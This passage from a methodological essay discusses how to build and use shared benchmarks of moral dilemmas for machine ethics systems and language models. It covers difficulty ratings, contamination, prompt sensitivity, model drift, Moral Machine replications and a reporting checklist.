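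This rating describes a problem's difficulty for a particular group of provers. The header of `GRP194+1` shows a rating of 0.11 in release 2.7.0, 0.50 in release 5.3.0 and 0.22 in release 7.5.0, although nobody had changed the problem's formulas since release 2.0.0. A rating can rise just because the comparison adds provers that are good at other problems but fail this one. A moderator who used this method to sort dilemmas into easy and hard would have to sort them again for each release.

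TPTP's maintainers published release 8.0.0 without updated ratings, because the new ratings could have revealed which problems might be eligible for the next competition.

Psychologists who design exams often use a more ambitious method, item response theory. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. In a common version, the probability that a system answers an entry correctly is

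P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the entry's difficulty. If they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the entry separates weak systems from strong ones.

We can apply the method to systems A and B, assuming for simplicity that a is always 1 and that the 100 old entries all have difficulty 0. A got 80% of the old entries right, so its ability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. B got 90% right, so its ability is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. On the 50 new entries, B got 60% right, so its ability minus their difficulty is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The new entries therefore have a difficulty of about 1.79.

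A was never tested on the new entries, but the formula predicts how it would have scored on them. Its ability minus their difficulty is about −0.41, which gives it a 40% chance of success on each, or about 20 of 50. A's total would then be 100 of 150, or 67%, compared with B's 80%. The estimate depends on the 100 shared entries, because without them a lower score could mean either a weaker system or harder questions.

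A real analysis has to estimate a difficulty for every entry, and usually a discrimination too, which requires results from many systems. An exam board may have thousands of candidates, but machine ethics has several dozen systems, most of which outsiders cannot easily run. The formula also represents each system's ability as a single number, so the predicted 40% could be far too low if A were a specialist in privacy and the new entries were mostly about privacy.

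The greater difficulty for ethics is that the method needs a scoring key. P is the probability of a correct answer, so someone must first decide which answer is correct. If testers use the majority's answer to a divided dilemma, θ measures how reliably a system gives that answer, and reversing the key could move the best system to last place. Testers should therefore restrict the method to entries that the repository accepts for scoring.

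For those entries it can also help moderators find mistakes. Sometimes an entry's a is negative, meaning that systems that do well elsewhere tend to fail it while poor ones pass. The systems might share a blind spot, but the reference answer may also be wrong, or the text may mislead careful readers, so a moderator should look at the entry again.

### What theorem proving has that ethics lacks

Nobody can settle whether Hal may break into Carla's house for insulin in the way that people can verify a theorem prover's result. They can check every step of the proof, and if the steps are valid, the conjecture follows from the axioms, whatever anybody thinks of it.

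The answer to a logical problem can nevertheless depend on a convention. In higher-order logic, a conjecture may be a theorem under one interpretation of the language but not under another. TPTP has a default interpretation, and any different result under another interpretation is listed in the problem's header.

Moderators could do the same with moral theories. In the Tunnel's entry, they could write on one line that a utilitarian system should drive on, given a particular list of utilities, and on another that the principle of double effect forbids both options under the same list. Testers could score each system against its own theory, but they could not rank a utilitarian system against a Kantian one, because the two would have different answer keys.

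Translating moral dilemmas is also harder. The library comes with programs that convert its problems into the formats of different provers, and the conversion requires no judgment about the subject matter. But someone who converts the Tunnel for HERA has to assign a numerical value to the child's survival. So two systems given the same entry may be solving slightly different problems.

As a precaution, researchers could ask two people to encode each entry independently, and compare systems only on entries where each system reaches the same decision with both encodings. This would double the encoding work and remove some interesting cases, since people are most likely to encode a case differently when they disagree about what matters in it.

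The treatment of biased problems transfers more easily. Some TPTP problems have versions designed to suit or defeat a particular prover. The maintainers keep these versions, label them as biased and leave them out of the difficulty ratings. A repository could treat a carmaker's forty favourable cases the same way, which seems fairer than rejecting cases that other people might want to use.

Ethics testers could also adopt a fixed vocabulary for results, as theorem provers do. Provers report a standard term for what they have established, or for why they failed, such as running out of time. A moral system might permit one option, permit several, forbid them all, or be unable to represent the case. If testers record all of these except the first as "wrong", they can't distinguish a system that forbids every option from one that can't represent the case because it has no concept of privacy.

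### Merging old collections

Pooling existing collections is a quicker way to get a large common test. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* for Delphi, a program that predicts how people would judge an action from a short description. Their Commonsense Norm Bank combines 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers in a uniform format.

Small changes in how an act is described can change Delphi's answer. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labels mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. A repository that linked variants would benefit from many sets of cases like these.

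Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of the examples from the bank that it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. Both systems were tested on the same material, unlike in most machine ethics results. But Delphi had trained on the rest of the bank and GPT-3 had not, so part of the gap of nearly 33 points may come from Delphi's familiarity with the style of the cases and the crowd workers' habits. Testing which system judges better in general would require cases from a source new to both.

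Pooling saves years of collecting, but the pool contains only what its sources contain, so it can become very large and still have the gaps they share. The bank's typical case is a phrase such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", which describes a person's action rather than a robot's and involves no choice between stated options.

A system's average score also depends on how many cases of each kind the pool contains. Suppose a pool has 9,000 cases about manners and 1,000 about safety. System C gets 90% of the manners cases right and 50% of the safety cases, for an overall score of 86%. System D gets 85% and 90%, for an overall score of 85.5%. C scores slightly higher overall, although it fails half the safety cases.

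These problems are manageable if the pool keeps each case's original wording, source and number, and if testers report a separate score for each source. Moderators could then add a new collection without changing the old scores, and remove one if its labels turned out to be bad.

### Has anyone reused a machine ethics collection?

Dennis and colleagues write that they know of no machine ethics benchmark used outside the team that created it, but acknowledge that they did not search systematically. Apart from DilemmaZ and the elder-care scenarios, the sets they discuss are fifteen text adventure games that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues annotated with moral labels, and a simulated smart grid in which programs learn to distribute electricity ethically.

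The claim is too strong if it covers Jiminy Cricket, the larger version of the games that Hendrycks's group published later. A different group, led by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, used Jiminy Cricket in 2022 to train and test its own agents. Jiang and colleagues mention this work because the agents used Delphi to predict which actions people would condemn. The claim may still be right about the other sets, and one outside user falls far short of the general acceptance that Dennis and colleagues are looking for.

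The exception is a set of games, probably because a game is a program. An agent types a command, the game responds, and the annotations record whether the action was harmful. A second team can compare its agent's score with earlier ones without translating anything or guessing what the first team meant. The smart grid has the same advantage for anyone who works on electricity. DilemmaZ and the elder-care scenarios are prose, so each new user has to encode them first.

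Such results are narrow, however. Dennis and colleagues remark that most of these sets do not aim to generalise beyond one type of agent in one domain. For example, an agent that stops stealing in a text adventure might still violate a patient's privacy.

Researchers who study language models reuse moral material much more often, though they frequently alter it. MoralBench, for example, is based on a psychological questionnaire and the moral foundations vignettes. According to Dennis and colleagues, a model taking it may only have to agree or disagree with a statement, or pick the more acceptable of two. These formats are convenient for testing, but they are a different task from rating how wrong an action is on a scale. Scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even though the cases come from the same source.

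A more useful study would run several machine ethics systems, built by different teams, on the same dilemmas. HERA does part of this by applying several ethical principles to one description of a case, but it compares principles within a single piece of software. In January 2026, *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* still listed such a study as its last planned milestone.

Such a study could start small, before a repository is finished. A team could take 20 common-sense dilemmas with undisputed answers, ask two people to encode each one for three existing systems, and run all 120 encodings. Twenty dilemmas would be too few to detect a modest difference between the systems. If one system got 18 right and another 14, and the first was right on every dilemma where they differed, the p-value would still be 0.125. But the team would learn how many of the dilemmas each system can represent,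 and how often a system's decision depends on who did the encoding.

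## Testing language models on public dilemmas

Language models don't need the entries to be encoded, so testers can run one on a whole repository in an afternoon. Many researchers have run similar tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. But a model may have been trained on the dilemmas, its answers can change with the wording of the question, and its owner may replace it a month later. Any of these problems can make two published scores impossible to compare.

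### Models that have already read the test

Developers train language models on internet text, which can include any public repository. Contamination is the presence of test cases or their answers in that training data. A contaminated model may score well by reproducing those answers, in which case testers learn little about how it would handle a new case.

Fables are an extreme example, because publishers have long printed the morals next to the stories. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari et al., 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories and asks models to pick the original moral of each from five options. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone out of a wolf's throat and asks for the reward he promised. The wolf replies that she got her head out of his mouth unharmed and should not ask for more. The correct moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. One wrong option, that desperation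 can turn foes into allies, fits only the beginning of the story.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original moral for 84.8% of the fables and GPT-4o for 84.0%. Marcuzzo and colleagues then altered the test to check whether the models relied on shortcuts. They replaced characters with similar ones, inserted adjectives from other fables, and put empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning and end. They also added wrong answers that matched the inserted adjectives and empty sentences. Together, these changes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 71.7%.

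Distraction explains this drop at least as well as memorisation, which the researchers think it may indicate. Replacing the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by less than two points, while adding empty sentences and wrong answers that match them lowered it by about eight. A model that had never seen the fables could also choose those wrong answers, and one that had memorised the fables might still recognise the story with a jackal in place of the wolf.

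In another version, "None of the other options" replaced the correct moral. GPT-4o chose it for only 30.1% of the fables and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 17.3%. The models had also judged every moral separately as true or false, and GPT-4o had rejected 21% of the morals that it now wrongly chose, while Claude had rejected 38%. The paper's summary that the best models contradict themselves in roughly 20% of cases therefore refers only to cases where a model wrongly picked a moral. Across all 709 fables, GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 15% and Claude on about 31%. Models may be similarly reluctant to choose "no option is permissible" when testers offer it as an answer to a dilemma.

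Marcuzzo and colleagues concede that most models have probably seen both the fables and their morals, so nobody can tell from a high score whether a model worked out the moral or recalled it. They think writing new stories would be a better remedy than altering old ones, but more expensive.

### Marker strings, withheld entries and fresh variants

The maintainers of a public repository can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, into every file. Developers who want to keep tests out of their training data can then discard any document that contains the string. Testers can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on text containing the string, but testers learn very little from a failure, because models do not memorise everything they train on.

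Marker strings work only if developers cooperate, and they protect only copies that include the string. Someone who discusses the Tunnel on a forum will probably copy the story without the string.

It is more reliable for the maintainers to keep some entries private and run the tests themselves. But outsiders then cannot search those entries, adapt them or check them for mistakes, and allowing this is much of the purpose of a repository. McGuire and colleagues could trace a well-known psychological finding to a few bad dilemmas only because they could examine every item. An engineer who contributed her lorry dilemma so that others would work on it might also object to keeping it private. The secrecy is also incomplete, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the entries to the company that runs it.

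A compromise is to withhold entries for a limited time. Suppose moderators accept 100 new entries, publish a random 50 in the next frozen release, and hold the other 50 for the following release. A model trained between the two releases gets 45 of the published entries right (90%) and 37 of the withheld ones (74%). Because the moderators chose at random, the two halves should be about equally hard, so the gap of 16 percentage points suggests contamination. With so few entries, chance could easily produce a gap of eight points.

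Testers can also generate new variants for each test. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) that models could not have seen their dilemmas in training, because a program produced and translated them for the study. However, new cases can still follow a familiar pattern. These dilemmas use the Moral Machine's design, and a model's training data may well include articles reporting that most people would spare the young.

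New material also becomes less suitable for testing over time. Reddit posts from early 2025 were a sensible choice for testing the models of that time, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them.

### The effect of wording, order and format

Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used such posts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* to measure how easily verdicts change. They asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in each of 2,939 conflicts. Then they altered the text or the instructions and counted how many verdicts changed.

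| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to sway the reader | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate field for standing instructions | 22.5% |
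| Giving no instructions, so that the model replies freely | 55.0% |

Even the small edits probably had some effect, though the researchers regard it as noise. The 8.3% includes every post on which any of three runs differed, whereas a single repeat would change fewer verdicts, perhaps 3% or 4%.

The effect of point of view matters more to a repository. When the researchers retold posts in the third person, 27.3% of verdicts changed, although two reviewers checked a sample of 100 altered texts and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict. A moderator who turns a Reddit post into a neutral entry makes a similar edit, and should treat the result as a new case rather than assume that a model's verdict on the original still applies.

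In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. This is not clearly a mistake, because a human reader might also find him less sympathetic after that sentence. Moving the instructions to another field, however, adds no information about the man.

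The last three rows of the table come from a smaller sample of 100 posts, balanced so that each of the four verdicts was equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The balanced sample therefore probably contained more posts whose verdicts changed easily, which makes the effect of the instructions look larger in comparison. The 55% is also uncertain because another model sorted the free replies into verdicts. When two people sorted 100 of these replies, they agreed on only 66%.

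Free-form replies are the closest to what users see. When the models were not told to judge, they put the blame solely on the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the standard format, and often gave supportive advice. Tests that force a choice may therefore measure behaviour that few users encounter.

A model's answer to a dilemma can depend on how the options are labelled and ordered. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models pairs of Moral Machine outcomes and changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This changed 53% of the decisions of Llama 2 7B, a small model, and 20% of those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Swapping the order of the outcomes changed 78% of the decisions of Mistral 7B, another small model, so it was mostly choosing by position. The same swap changed 19% of Llama 3.1 70B's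 decisions. The settings allowed some randomness, so a few answers would have changed anyway.

Jin and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, using five paraphrases of each prompt. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, well above the 37.5% expected if each answer were a coin toss. In the other cases, about a quarter of the total, the verdict depended heavily on the phrasing.

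*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". This is a problem for yes-or-no questions, because a model with that bias might answer "no" to both "Should the robot enter the bathroom?" and "Should the robot stay outside?"

Testers can deal with some of the effects of option order by presenting every entry in both orders. They should report how often the model made the same decision in both orders, as well as the average result. With the average alone, a model that always picks the first option would look evenly split on every dilemma.

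### Models that change after the test

A company can change a language model without renaming it. Dennis and colleagues list several ways this happens: new weights, safety rules or default settings, a different hidden system message, or an added tool such as web search. They call for four remedies.

Testers should report the exact model version and the date of each test. Many companies offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but they eventually withdraw them. Testers should also publish all the settings they control, including their system message, the amount of randomness, the limit on text length, and any tools. They cannot publish a system message that the company keeps hidden.

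The third remedy is to store the model's answers. Other researchers can then apply a new scoring rule to them after the model is no longer available, although they cannot test it on new entries. Finally, testers should repeat the test at intervals and report how much the answers changed.

Results from 2024 show how much a version can matter. In a study of 52 models, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, measured how far each model's preferences in Moral Machine scenarios were from people's, with 0 meaning a perfect match:

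- GPT-4, January 2024 version: 0.6
- Llama 3 70B: 0.7
- GPT-4, April 2024 version: 0.8.

GPT-4's January version was 0.1 closer to people than Llama was, and its April version was 0.1 further away. The change of 0.2 between versions was twice the gap between the two models, though these figures are rounded. The versions had different dated names, so readers can tell them apart. If the researchers had tested only one version and called it "GPT-4", readers could not have known whether the ranking still held three months later.

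A model can drift, or change while its name stays the same. To measure drift, testers have to separate it from ordinary randomness. Suppose they run a model twice on the same day and its verdicts match on 188 of 200 entries, but six months later only 160 match the earlier verdicts. Disagreement has risen from 6% to 20%, so drift probably accounts for about 14 percentage points. The model's score might still be unchanged, if 20 of the 40 changed verdicts went from wrong to right and the other 20 from right to wrong.

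It also helps to include a model that anyone can download and keep, such as one of the Llama models. If the downloaded file gives different results on the second date, the testers have changed something themselves.

### The same crash scenarios in different hands

The Moral Machine's scenario design is a good test of whether sharing material leads to comparable results, because the procedure for generating the scenarios is public, the human answers are available, and several teams have run the scenarios on language models.

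| Study | Models | Scenarios | Answer format | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, 2023 | 4 | 50,000, or 10,000 for GPT-4 | "Case 1" or "Case 2" | AMCE, nine attributes |
| bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024 | 52, including the first 4 | 5,000 to 50,000 | The same | The same |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | 19 | 460 in each of 107 languages, in both orders | Completing "it should save" | Percentages, six attributes |
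| Oh and Demberg, 2025 | 8 | 50,000, or 10,000 for GPT-4 | "Case 1" or "Case 2", "(A)" or "(B)", and other variants | AMCE, nine attributes |

AMCE stands for average marginal component effect, the difference that an attribute makes to a group's chance of being spared. If people spare humans over pets 80% of the time, they spare the pets 20% of the time, and the AMCE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. To compare a model with people, the researchers calculate this for each of nine attributes and combine the differences:

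distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's values and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones.

The first two studies are the easiest to compare. Kazuhiro Takemoto worked on both, and the second kept the first's prompt and measure and included its results, so all 52 models appear in one table. The scores exclude scenarios in which a model declined to choose. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a usable answer about 95% of the time and Llama 2 7B about 80%, while a larger Llama 2 model gave almost none and was left out of the comparison.

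An AMCE can also record a mistake as a moral preference. In the 2023 study, the choices of Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto prompted the model for reasons, its answers often included the false claim that this choice would result in fewer deaths.

Oh and Demberg repeated the test of Llama 2 7B using Takemoto's method and got nearly identical results. They then found that the program that generated the scenarios had not distributed the attributes evenly between the two cases. In the scenarios about humans and pets, a model that always answered "Case 1" would have spared the pets about 75% of the time. In the scenarios with passengers on one side and pedestrians on the other, the two groups always came in the same order, so nobody could tell whether a model preferred pedestrians or just preferred one of the case labels.

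When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, many of the preferences differed substantially from those in the 2023 study. This also casts doubt on parts of the 2024 study, which followed the earlier procedure. In that study, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers to strongly favouring pedestrians between two versions, with the AMCE moving from −0.7 to 0.7. If the scenarios were again unbalanced, the new version may simply have chosen the other label more often.

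Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting every scenario in both orders, but they measured distances on a different scale from Takemoto's. Suppose a model always spares humans, while people do so 80% of the time. As proportions, these differ by 0.2. As AMCE values, they are 1.0 and 0.6, so they differ by 0.4. Llama 3.1 70B had a distance of 0.58 in English in Jin's study and 0.7 in Takemoto's, which makes the model look closer to humans in Jin's study. Converted to AMCE, however, 0.58 becomes about 1.16, and that covers only six of the nine attributes.

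Studies also differ in the human answers they use for comparison. Takemoto used worldwide averages, whereas Jin and colleagues compared a model's answers in each language with those of people from countries where it is spoken. Llama 3.1 70B had a distance of 0.38 from human answers in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, but part of that gap may come from differences between the human groups rather than from the model.

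Drift cannot explain all of the disagreements, because the 2023 study, Jin and colleagues, and Oh and Demberg all tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto placed the GPT-4 family closest to people, whereas in Jin's study only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, had a distance below 0.6. The teams would need to run the same scenarios with the same prompt to find out how much of this difference comes from the measure.

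Readers can safely compare models within Jin's study or within Oh and Demberg's balanced one if the prompt is the same. They can cautiously compare Takemoto's two studies with each other, except on passengers versus pedestrians and swerving versus staying on course. Across teams, they can compare only the direction of a few preferences. The larger models generally spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

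All the studies before 2025 also report that some models have more extreme preferences than people. That may be true, but one model's answers are more like one person's than a population's. A person who always spares humans would look just as extreme compared with the average of millions of people.

Sharing the design let Oh and Demberg repeat the first study closely enough to find its fault. To get comparable scores, the teams would also have had to share the scenarios, the prompt and the measure.

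### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column shows what a team might report after testing a model on 100 entries, including the Tunnel. The details are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Entries | Release 1.2.0, with a list of all 100 names, including `VEH0017-2`. Texts unchanged |
| Risk of contamination | Entries published in January 2026. According to the developer, the training data end in November 2025. The model could not complete the marker string |
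| Model | Full name with version date, accessed through the company's programming interface |
| Dates of testing | 2 March and 1 September 2026 |
| Settings | Complete prompt and system message, randomness setting, length limit. No tools |
| Order and labels | Both orders, each with "1/2" and "A/B". Same decision in all four for 81 entries |
| Repeats | Two runs on each date. 5% of verdicts differed within a day and 12% between the dates |
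| Refusals | 7 entries, counted separately and not as errors |
| Sorting of free replies | None needed, because the model had to choose an option |
| Reference answers and measure | Scored entries only, with the source of each answer and the formula for the score |
| Fixed comparison | A downloaded model, run on both dates with the same results |
| Stored outputs | Every reply in a public archive, except replies to withheld entries |
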